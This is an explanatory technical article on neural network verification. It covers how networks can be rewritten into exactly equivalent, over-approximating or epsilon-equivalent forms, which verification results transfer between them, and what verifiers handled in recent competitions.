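# Rewriting neural networks into equivalent or approximate forms for verification

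## What it takes to verify a neural network, and why one would rewrite it first

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. Testing cannot do this, because a test checks one input at a time and the set usually contains infinitely many. Engineers want such proofs for networks that advise pilots, classify road signs or screen the replies of medical chatbots. Because these proofs take a lot of computation, researchers may first rewrite the network as one that is easier to analyse, prove the property for the new network, and then apply the conclusion to the original. The new network may compute exactly the same function as the original, bound it from above, or only approximate it, and this relationship determines what the proof establishes about the original.

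### Networks as piecewise linear functions

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. Most work on verification assumes the ReLU activation, max(0, x), which passes positive values and replaces negative ones by zero. Number the layers from 1 (the input) to n (the output), and write Vᵢ for the values in layer i, Wᵢ for its matrix of weights and Bᵢ for its biases. In the notation of Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, a hidden layer computes

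Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

and the output layer computes Vₙ = WₙVₙ₋₁ + Bₙ, with no ReLU.

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃.

Each hidden neuron divides the input plane along a line, and is positive (on) on one side and zero (off) on the other. An input's activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off. Three lines cut the plane into at most seven pieces, so the three neurons cannot produce all eight combinations of on and off. The missing one here has h₃ on and both h₁ and h₂ off, which is impossible because two numbers that are not positive cannot add up to more than 1. Each of the seven pieces is a linear region, on which the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). For example, y = x₁ + x₂ where h₁ and h₂ are on and h₃ is off, and y = 2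 − x₁ − x₂ where all three are on.

The number of regions depends on the number of inputs as well as neurons. With two inputs, k neurons in one layer give at most 1 + k + k(k−1)/2 regions, so fifty neurons give at most 1,276. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2ᵏ activation patterns can occur. Later layers divide the regions further. *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* (Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam, 2019) represents the patterns as a decision tree that branches layer by layer, and cites Zaslavsky's theorem on how hyperplanes divide space to explain why many of the branches are empty.

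### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output that describes a violation. The question is whether some input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. If no such x exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. If one exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and x is a counterexample.

The standard example is local robustness of an image classifier around a photograph that it correctly labels as a stop sign. P holds for images whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by at most some ε, and Q holds when another class scores at least as high as "stop sign". An UNSAT result then guarantees the label for every image in that small box, but not for photographs of stop signs outside it.

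Q in this example is a list of alternatives, one for each wrong class. Elboher and colleagues show how a few extra neurons can combine such a list into a single number. If class 1 is correct, ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₃ − y₁) is positive exactly when class 2 or class 3 scores higher than class 1. Much of the literature can therefore assume one output y and a violation of the form y > c.

A verification method is sound if its verdict "the property holds" is always true. It is complete if, given enough time, it determines for every query whether the property holds. A sound but incomplete method may answer "unknown", which leaves the user without a proof but does not mislead them.

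### Why the problem is hard

For ReLU networks, the verification problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a counterexample can be found efficiently given its activation pattern, which is short. Fixing the pattern makes every neuron affine, so a linear program can search that region in polynomial time. The 2017 paper on the Reluplex solver showed that the problem is also at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-part clauses can be true, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recount in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

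ReLU neurons can encode a 3-SAT formula. Each input stands for a logical variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise, so the sum of all such neurons is the number of false clauses. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, each variable also gets a pair of neurons that compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which on the interval from 0 to 1 is zero only at 0 and 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast, which nobody knows how to do.

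NP-completeness concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annual competition includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and that four tools settled all of them.

In practice, how hard a network is to verify depends on how many neurons can switch between on and off within the region that P describes. A neuron is stable if it is always on there, and so passes its weighted sum through unchanged, or always off, and so contributes zero. Stable neurons don't complicate the analysis. The remaining neurons are unstable, and each may require the verifier to consider two cases, so k unstable neurons may produce 2ᵏ cases. The same network can therefore be easy to verify on a tiny box around an image but infeasible to verify on a larger one.

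### How verifiers compute their answers

Suppose that in the small network above, x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and we want to prove that y ≤ 1.05. The true range of y on this box is 0.3 to 1, so the property holds.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. It does the reverse for the upper limit. The sum inside the third neuron, x₁ + x₂ − 1, lies between 0.2 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.7 and 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1. These limits have opposite signs, so the neuron is unstable, and its value after the ReLU lies between 0 and 0.1. The other two neurons have positive lower limits, so they are stable, with h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. The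 output then lies between 0.2 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1 and 0.6 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.1. These limits contain the true range, as soundness requires, but the upper limit of 1.1 is above 1.05, so the method returns "unknown".

The slack arises because intervals ignore how neurons depend on each other. The limit of 1.1 combines the largest x₁ and x₂ with h₃ = 0, although h₃ is 0.1 for those inputs. Such errors grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran a sharper method on digit classifiers but used intervals for some intermediate layers. The lower limits moved by up to 5.64 in their 256×4 network and by up to 792 in the deeper 256×6 network.

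Zonotopes track part of the dependence between quantities. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = 0.4 + 0.2e₁ and x₂ = 0.3 + 0.2e₂. Weighted sums of these expressions can be computed exactly. An unstable ReLU is bent, so it has no exact expression of this form. The method instead encloses it in a slanted strip and adds a new unknown to cover the strip's width. On the example, the standard strip gives limits of 0.3 and 1.075, which are tighter than those from intervals but still too loose.

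Linear bound propagation, best known through the algorithm CROWN, traps each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the weighted sum z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. CROWN substitutes these lines backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. In the example this gives y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 2λ(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With λ = 0 the limit is again 1.1. With λ = ½ the inputs cancel, leaving y ≤ 1 and a proof of the property. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. In larger networks even the best slopes often leave a gap, and for that reason bound propagation alone is incomplete.

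Mixed-integer programming closes the gap by describing the ReLU exactly. It gives each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and imposes h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and a = 0 forces h = 0. Stable neurons need no such variable. A general-purpose solver then searches for the largest y. Kumar and colleagues instead use the solver to find the minimum and maximum of a single neuron's weighted sum, which show whether that neuron is stable.

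Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with case splitting. The verifier first tries bound propagation. If that fails, it picks an unstable neuron, creates one subproblem in which the neuron is on and one in which it is off, and repeats the process on each. If h₃ is off in the example, then y = x₁ + x₂ with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. If it is on, then y = 2 − x₁ − x₂ with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Either way, y is at most 1. The conditions on x₁ + x₂ are needed because without x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the first case would still give a bound of 1.1. The β-CROWN algorithm includes such conditions in the bound computation through Lagrange multipliers, and a graphics processor can then process thousands of subproblems at once. For networks with few inputs, tools often split the input box instead of splitting on neurons.

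### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP gives the clearest picture of current scale, because the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost with a time limit for each query. The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Splitting accounts for much of its lead on proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to its 1,982. (It also took part in fewer benchmarks.)

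The winner's results on five sets of queries show how loosely difficulty follows size:

| Benchmark in 2026 | Parameters | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
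| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The largest network was fully solved, but some of its queries let only one pixel vary. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but their attention layers contain nonlinear operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The percentages for the last three sets also understate ordinary performance, since the proposers had removed queries that plain CROWN could verify. Another tool, ACT, produced claimed proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That result calls for caution because the proposers had also removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may fail to expose an unsound verifier.

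Separate results support the same point about size with the architecture held constant. The proposer of one 2026 benchmark gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each query on image classifiers trained to be robust. It timed out on 14.33% of 10,000 queries for a wide convolutional network trained for perturbations of 2/255, compared with 1.32% for the same architecture trained for 8/255.

Network size still affects memory use. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores anything of its own. The competition's largest network, VGGNet16, was also the largest in the previous year's list, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) give in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In safeNLP, a benchmark on chatbot safety, verifiers check classifiers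 with about 4,000 parameters that read numerical summaries of sentences, but the proof does not cover the language model that produces the summaries.

Benchmark designers already substitute simpler networks because of these limits. The transformer benchmark's designers cut the number of layers and attention heads and replaced one kind of normalisation with another. For a database application, the same team and collaborators at Northeastern University trained a single network to replace a tree of several, because verifiers could not handle the switch between them. These substitutes are useful for comparing tools, but a proof about a substitute does not by itself cover the system it replaced.

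A systematic rewrite is meant to keep that link. Elboher and colleagues propose verifying a much smaller network, built so that any property proved for it also holds for the original. There is also direct evidence that a network's form affects how hard it is to verify, even when the function it computes stays the same. Relusplitter, a benchmark generator by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes a network and a property and turns stable neurons into unstable ones, producing a second network with identical outputs on which the property is harder to verify. Rewriting for verification is meant to make the property easier to verify instead.

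## What it can mean for two networks to be the same

A rewritten network can match the original to different degrees, from identical outputs on every possible input to the same labels on a batch of test data. Below, f is the original network, g is the rewritten one, and D is the input region the relation covers. Except for classifiers, the networks here have a single output, and the verification query is whether f exceeds a limit c anywhere on D.

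### Identical outputs

Kumar and colleagues define the two strictest relations. Two networks f and g are equivalent everywhere if f(x) = g(x) for every possible input x. They are equivalent on a region D if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D, though they may differ on other inputs.

The small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), illustrates the difference. Swapping its first two neurons, together with their weights, gives a network that is equivalent everywhere. Replacing ReLU(x₁) by x₁ and ReLU(x₂) by x₂ gives a network that is equivalent only where both inputs are at least zero. This region includes the box from the earlier example, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. At the point (−1, 0), the original outputs 0 and the new network outputs −1.

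If f and g have identical outputs, any proof or counterexample found for g also holds for f. If g never exceeds c, neither does f, and if g(x) > c for some x, then f(x) > c for the same x. If the networks are equivalent everywhere, this is true for any region and any property of the output. If they are equivalent only on D, it is guaranteed only for queries whose region lies inside D, so a user who verifies g on a slightly larger box learns nothing about f in the added part.

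Kumar and colleagues also define a global linear approximation, which matches f except possibly near the boundaries between linear regions. A proof about the approximation therefore doesn't cover f near those boundaries.

### Outputs that err in one direction

The network g is an over-approximation of f on D if g(x) ≥ f(x) for every x in D. Elboher and colleagues build their smaller networks to satisfy this condition. If g never exceeds c on D, neither does f. But an input x with g(x) > c may still have f(x) ≤ c, so the user has to run f on x to check that the counterexample is real. If f(x) ≤ c, the counterexample is spurious, and the query stays open until refinement or another method settles it.

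Deleting the third neuron of the small network produces an over-approximation, because that neuron only subtracts from the output. The remaining network, g(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), has a maximum of 1.1 on the box, which proves that f stays below 1.15. It doesn't prove the limit of 1.05, because g outputs 1.1 at (0.6, 0.5). This counterexample is spurious, since f outputs only 0.9 there. The limit of 1.05 holds for f on the whole box.

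Whether to use an over-approximation or an under-approximation depends on the query. Proving that f stays above a lower limit requires an under-approximation g, with g(x) ≤ f(x) throughout D. An over-approximation cannot prove this. If the query is whether f stays below an upper limit, any counterexample found on an under-approximation is also a counterexample for f, but a proof does not carry over.

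When a network has several outputs, "above" no longer has a single meaning, so some methods let g output a set. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, require the set g(x) to contain f(x) for every allowed x. If none of these sets contains an output that violates the property, f satisfies it. They propose recording two proofs, one that the property holds for g and one that this containment holds, so that an independent program can check both.

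Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, state a still weaker requirement. If the reduced network is safe for a given input region and set of unsafe outputs, the original must be safe for them too. This is enough to answer that query, but a different query generally requires a new reduced network.

### Outputs within a fixed distance

The networks are ε-equivalent on D if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D. It follows that f(x) is at most g(x) + ε and at least g(x) − ε, which gives three cases:

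- If g(x) ≤ c − ε for every x in D, then f never exceeds c on D, and the property holds.
- If g(x) > c + ε for some x in D, then f(x) > c, and x is a genuine counterexample.
- If the largest value of g on D is above c − ε but no higher than c + ε, then g alone does not decide the query.

In the undecided case, the user can still run f at the point where g is largest. If f exceeds c there, the query is settled. Otherwise, f may still exceed c at another input.

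On the box, the small network is ε-equivalent to g(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 0.1 with ε = 0.1, because the term that g leaves out lies between 0 and 0.2. The largest value of g is 1.0. This proves every limit of 1.1 or more and refutes every limit below 0.9, so the limit of 1.05 falls in the undecided band. Adding ε to the output of g gives an over-approximation, and subtracting ε gives an under-approximation. An ε-equivalent network therefore provides both, with a gap of 2ε between them.

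For networks with several outputs, the value of ε also depends on the distance measure. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) compares the outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). The largest single difference is 0.1, the differences add up to 0.2, and the Euclidean distance is about 0.12. From here on, ε limits the largest single difference. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) applies the same idea to quantisation, the rounding of a network's weights to fewer bits. Its "guaranteed quantization error" is an upper bound on how far the outputs of the rounded and original networks can differ over a given input set.

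### The same winning class

A classifier outputs a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Two classifiers f and g are top-1 equivalent on D if they pick the same class for every x in D. Any property that depends only on the labels chosen on D then holds for both classifiers or for neither. For example, if g labels every image in a small box within D "stop sign", so does f, and f mislabels any image in D that g mislabels.

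Top-1 equivalence guarantees nothing about the values of the scores. Suppose g multiplies every score of f by 10. The highest score stays the highest, so the two networks are top-1 equivalent everywhere. But if f gives an input scores of 1 and 0, g gives it 10 and 0. Classifiers commonly convert scores into confidences with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. For this input, the confidence in the winning class is 73% under f and above 99.99% under g. A system that refers every case below 90% to a person would refer this one if it ran f, but not if it ran g. The query "can the top score exceed 5?" may also have different answers for the two networks.

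Two networks can produce close scores and still assign different labels. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) describes classifiers that are ε-equivalent but not top-1 equivalent on the same region. If every score can change by at most ε, the highest score can fall by ε while another rises by ε, so the margin between the highest score and the runner-up can shrink by at most 2ε. The winning class therefore stays the same whenever the margin exceeds 2ε.

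With ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.6. A margin of 0.7 is enough because at least 0.1 of it remains. A margin of 0.5 is too small because scores of 2.0 and 1.5 could become 1.7 and 1.8, which reverses their order. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) show in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* that the condition is tight, meaning that for any smaller margin, some change of size ε alters the winner. A particular rewrite may still not produce that change.

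The argument also works with the margin of g, the network the verifier analyses. To prove that f labels every input in a region "stop sign", it is enough to prove that g scores "stop sign" more than 2ε above every other label throughout the region.

Knowing more about the errors relaxes the condition. As Zhou and colleagues note, a shift that moves all scores by the same amount changes no ranking, however large it is. The error limits may also differ between classes. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the margin is 1, the winner's score can move by up to 0.7 and the rival's by up to 0.2. Together these changes can reduce the margin by at most 0.9, so the order stays the same even though 0.7 is more than half the margin.

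Teuber and colleagues link margins to confidence. If softmax gives the top class a confidence of at least δ, all the other classes together have at most 1 − δ, so the margin over each of them is at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.65 this is about 0.62. With ε = 0.3, every input that f classifies with at least 65% confidence therefore keeps its label. They use this link to define a weaker relation, δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires g to give the same label as f only where f has a confidence of at least δ. They weaken the requirement because pruning (deleting weights or neurons) invariably changes some decisions, so full top-1 equivalence rarely holds on large regions.

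Proving that a relation holds between two networks can be as hard as proving the property itself. Eleftheriadis and colleagues check equivalence by asking a solver for an input on which the two networks' outputs break the relation. For ReLU networks, deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for ε-equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for top-1 equivalence. A rewrite therefore saves work mainly when g's construction guarantees the relation, or when the two networks are so similar that a specialised comparison is fast.

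### Agreement on a sample of data

When no such guarantee exists, the usual evidence is agreement on a sample, meaning that f and g give the same answer on all or most of n test inputs. Compressed networks usually come with this kind of evidence. Ladner and Althoff observe that quantisation and pruning lack formal error bounds and therefore cannot support formal verification.

Agreement on a sample doesn't prove that two networks agree on every input, but it does give a statistical bound if the test inputs are drawn independently from some distribution. If the networks disagree on a fraction p of that distribution, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for n = 10,000 and p = 0.0003. After 10,000 matches in a row, one can therefore be 95% confident that the networks disagree on less than 0.03% of inputs. If a verifier has also proved that g gives every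 input in D an acceptable label, then, with the same confidence, f does so for at least 99.97% of inputs drawn from D in the same way. This bound doesn't help against an attacker, who searches for the remaining inputs instead of drawing at random.

Testing can prove equivalence only when the set of possible inputs is small enough to test completely. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) translates a network with two inputs, each either −1 or +1, into a Petri net (a diagram of states and transitions) and proves the two equivalent by comparing them on all four possible inputs. Complete testing is infeasible for an image of 784 black or white pixels, which has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values.

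Two networks can also agree on almost all inputs even though one of them fails on the inputs that matter. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 medical scans show a tumour, and that f flags those 100 and clears the rest. A network g that clears every scan agrees with f on 99.9% of them but misses every tumour. It is also very easy to verify. Its output never changes, so it is robust to small changes in the scan, but f may not be. Testing both networks on the tumour scans alone would reveal the difference.

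Experiments on quantised networks have found milder versions of this failure. In *When Bits Break Recourse*, Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026) studied recourse, the advice to a person on what to change to get a different decision. On ADULT, a standard dataset of census records, 12.1% of the changes that worked on the full-precision model failed on a model quantised for accuracy. Also training the quantised model to preserve these outcomes reduced the figure to 6.1% at matched accuracy and size. The advice concerns inputs close to a decision boundary, where small changes to a network have the most effect.

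Zhou and colleagues found that the effect of rounding a network's weights depends heavily on the task. Rounding to 4 bits changed the top answer for 3–6% of inputs when they used a model as a classifier, and for 33–46% of queries when they used it to retrieve the most similar item. They attribute this to training, which pushes a classifier's correct class away from all the others but separates a retrieval model's items only from a sample of other items, leaving small margins. They also found that averages hide individual changes. For CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, the share of queries that ranked the right image first fell by only 1.3%, but about one in ten of the queries it had answered correctly became wrong. Newly correct answers to other queries made up for most of the loss.

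The same team also offers a test for individual answers. They run both models on unlabelled calibration inputs, measure how far rounding shifts the relevant score differences, and set a threshold near the top of the measured range. They then trust the quantised model's answer only if its margin reaches the threshold. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, the probability that an answer is both trusted and different from the original's is at most a chosen α. This probability is taken over all inputs, including untrusted ones, so with α = 5% and only a tenth of inputs trusted, up to half of the trusted answers could still differ.

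### How errors accumulate when rewrites are chained

Verification often uses several rewrites in a row, from f to g₁, then to g₂, and so on. Exact equivalence and top-1 equivalence both hold across any number of steps, but only on inputs that lie in the region of every step. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) relies on this chaining when it compares two implementations of a model through a series of rewrite rules, each of which preserves equivalence.

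ε-equivalence does not survive in this way, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues warn. If three networks output 0, 0.08 and 0.16, each is within 0.1 of the next, but the outer two are not within 0.1 of each other. The errors add up: after steps with errors ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ, the final network is within ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ of the original. Five steps of 0.1 each give a total of 0.5, and the margin needed to protect a label grows from 0.2 to 1.0. Rates of disagreement add up as well. Ten steps that each change 0.1% of labels on the same distribution can change up to 1% in total.

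Over-approximations stay sound when chained, because f ≤ g₁ and g₁ ≤ g₂ imply f ≤ g₂. Elboher and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for merging neurons layer by layer in set-valued networks. Chaining also loosens the bounds and produces more spurious counterexamples. When Ladner and Althoff merge several groups of neurons in the same layer, the error intervals add, so [−0.1, 0.2] and [−0.05, 0.1] give [−0.15, 0.3].

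Combining different relations can prevent proofs or counterexamples from transferring to the original network f. If g₁ is ε-equivalent to f and g₂ over-approximates g₁, then f(x) ≤ g₂(x) + ε. A proof that g₂ stays at or below c − ε still proves that f stays at or below c, but a high value of g₂ no longer shows that f exceeds c. After an over-approximation followed by an under-approximation, neither proofs nor counterexamples transfer.

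These sums apply to errors measured at the output. Errors made inside a network can grow much faster, because later layers multiply them. Suppose a layer receives the values v in f and v′ in g, and has weights W and biases b in f and W′ and b′ in g. Teuber and colleagues use the fact that the two weighted sums then differ by

W(v − v′) + (W − W′)v′ + (b − b′).

The first term is the difference built up in earlier layers, multiplied by this layer's weights. The other two terms add the difference introduced by this layer's own rewrite. ReLU never enlarges a difference. If the absolute weights into each neuron sum to 3 and each layer contributes up to 0.01 of its own, the error can grow from 0.01 after the first layer to 0.04, 0.13, 0.40 and then 1.21 after the fifth, although the five contributions sum to only 0.05.

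This is a worst case, and the actual errors may partly cancel. Teuber and colleagues therefore track the signed difference through both networks. For large models, even the worst case can be infeasible to calculate. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) considered such a layer-by-layer calculation for quantised language models. It had no bounds on the initial error or on how far each layer could amplify it, so it obtained no numerical limit and based its guarantees on samples instead.

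A verdict of "equivalent" can also permit small differences in the output without giving a bound ε on their combined effect. DIRIGO, a checker for numerical programs described in *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026), separates true identities from approximations that a user may choose to treat as equal, such as two formulas for GELU (a smooth alternative to ReLU) that give slightly different values. The tool's evaluation treats them as equal unless otherwise specified.

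### The relations compared

The table sums up the transfer rules for the query "can f exceed c on D?" and, where they apply, for labels.

| Relation between f and g | What transfers from g to f | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent everywhere | Proofs and counterexamples, for any region and any property of the output | Claims about individual hidden neurons |
| Equivalent on D | Proofs and counterexamples, for any region inside D | Anything about inputs outside D |
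| Over-approximation on D | Proofs that f ≤ c | Counterexamples, unless running f confirms them; proofs of lower limits |
| ε-equivalent on D | A proof if g ≤ c − ε throughout D; a counterexample if g(x) > c + ε; the winning class where its margin under g exceeds 2ε | A verdict when the largest value of g lies between these limits; labels with smaller margins |
| Top-1 equivalent on D | Proofs and counterexamples about the chosen label | Anything about scores, margins or confidence |
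| Agreement on a sample | A limit, at a stated confidence level, on how often f and g disagree on inputs from the same distribution | Any claim about every input, or about inputs from another source |

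## Rewrites that keep the output the same for every input

Some rewrites change a network's weights or layers without changing its output for any input, so proofs and counterexamples carry over between the two networks for any input region. Some of these rewrites make the network smaller, some make it easier for a verifier to read, and some do neither.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, does not change the network's output, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings for a layer of d neurons, so a layer of ten has 3,628,800.

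ReLU neurons can also be rescaled. For any λ > 0, ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the network's output unchanged. The third neuron of the small network from the earlier sections contributes −2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to the output. With λ = 4, the contribution becomes −½ReLU(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 4). At (0.6, 0.5), the sum inside the ReLU rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but the contribution stays −0.2. At (0.2, 0.1), the neuron is off in both versions and contributes 0. A negative λ can change the output. With λ = −1, the contribution would become 2ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is 1.4 at (0.2, 0.1) instead of 0.

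Reordering or rescaling neurons doesn't make a property easier to verify. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's lower and upper limits by λ but keeps their signs, so an unstable neuron stays unstable. These changes matter more for comparing networks, because they can make two networks that compute the same function look unrelated.

### Whether other changes are possible

One simple way to check whether two networks are equivalent is to scale every neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, sort the neurons in each layer by their weights, and compare the two networks number by number. Matching results prove equivalence, but differing results prove the networks different only if reordering and rescaling neurons are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function.

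Early uniqueness results were for networks with the tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped function. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), sign flips, rather than rescaling, keep the output of these networks the same. Sussmann (1992) gave conditions under which the smallest network for a function is unique, according to Grillo and Montúfar (2026), *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. Fefferman (1994) gave conditions under which the output of a tanh network determines its architecture and weights, apart from the standard changes.

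For ReLU networks, the general results guarantee uniqueness only for some weight settings of an architecture. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that such settings exist when no layer is wider than the one before and the input and hidden layers have width at least two. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved the same when no layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar extended the result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. Every sufficiently small change to one of the unique settings they find gives another, so the function can vary in as many independent directions as the network has parameters, minus one for each hidden neuron's scaling factor. The small network has 13 weights and biases and three hidden neurons, so networks of its shape have ten such directions.

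*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives geometric conditions under which two networks of the same shape must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling, if they agree on a region of the input space. Under these conditions, such networks agree on every input.

Other weight settings allow further changes to the weights that leave the function the same, which Grigsby and colleagues call hidden symmetries. The inputs to a neuron in the second hidden layer are never negative, so if its weights and bias are all negative, it is always off and small changes to them have no effect. If two neurons in consecutive layers are never on together, small changes to the weight between them also have no effect, because at least one of the two always outputs zero.

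In experiments with randomly initialised networks, Grigsby and colleagues estimated that the chance of having no hidden symmetry falls towards 0 as depth increases and rises towards 1 as the input and the layers widen together. Training may change these probabilities. The earlier *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) showed that the parameter settings that produce a single function can form disconnected pieces. A search that moves through equivalent networks in small steps may therefore miss some of them.

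Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe a less obvious hidden symmetry. Consider the neuron

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1).

The outer neuron is on only if x₁ is above 1, so nothing depends on where exactly below 1 the first inner neuron switches on. One can add 1 to the inner neuron's bias and subtract 1 from the outer neuron's:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 1) − ReLU(x₂) − 2).

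At (3, 1) both expressions equal 1, and both equal 0 whenever x₁ is 1 or less. Unlike rescaling, this shift can make a network easier to verify. When x₁ is between −0.5 and 2 and x₂ is between 0 and 1, the first inner neuron is unstable in the original but always on in the rewritten version. The outer neuron is unstable in both, so the shift reduces the number of unstable neurons from two to one.

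For networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues determine exactly when hidden symmetries exist. They exclude weight settings with exact coincidences, such as two neurons that switch along the same line. A hidden symmetry then exists in three cases:

- A neuron in the second layer has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it is always off.
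- A neuron in the second layer has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it is always on.
- Every neuron in the second layer has a positive weight on the same first-layer neuron, while all its other weights and its bias are negative, as in the example above.

The test needs only the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. Their bounds put the share of weight settings without hidden symmetries between 62% and 82% for two hidden layers of three neurons, and between 99.0% and 99.5% for two layers of ten. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two networks in this class are equivalent on every input. They expect wider and deeper networks to be much harder. For instance, checking layers in pairs is not enough for a network with three hidden layers, because each pair of consecutive layers can have unique weights even when the whole network does not.

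No rewrite that is exact for every input can narrow the layers of a network without hidden symmetries while keeping its depth. If a neuron could be removed without changing the output, one could replace it with a neuron that has arbitrary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. This would produce many equivalent networks that reordering and rescaling do not connect, so the original network would have hidden symmetries. The converse is false. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks that cannot lose a neuron but still have hidden symmetries, so even a smallest network may lack a unique standard form.

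Finding removable neurons is also hard in general. An always-off neuron is the simplest case, but Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) prove in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* that checking whether a neuron is stable on a given region is NP-hard. Practical methods look for redundancy that is visible in the weights.

### Merging neurons with proportional weights

Suppose two neurons in the same layer compute

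p = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) and q = ReLU(3x₁ + 6x₂ − 3),

and a neuron in the next layer uses 4p + 2q. The weights and bias of q are three times those of p, so q = 3p for every input, and the next layer can use 10p instead. At (1, 1), p is 2 and q is 6, so both expressions give 20. The factor must be positive. The neurons ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) are never on together, so neither value determines the other.

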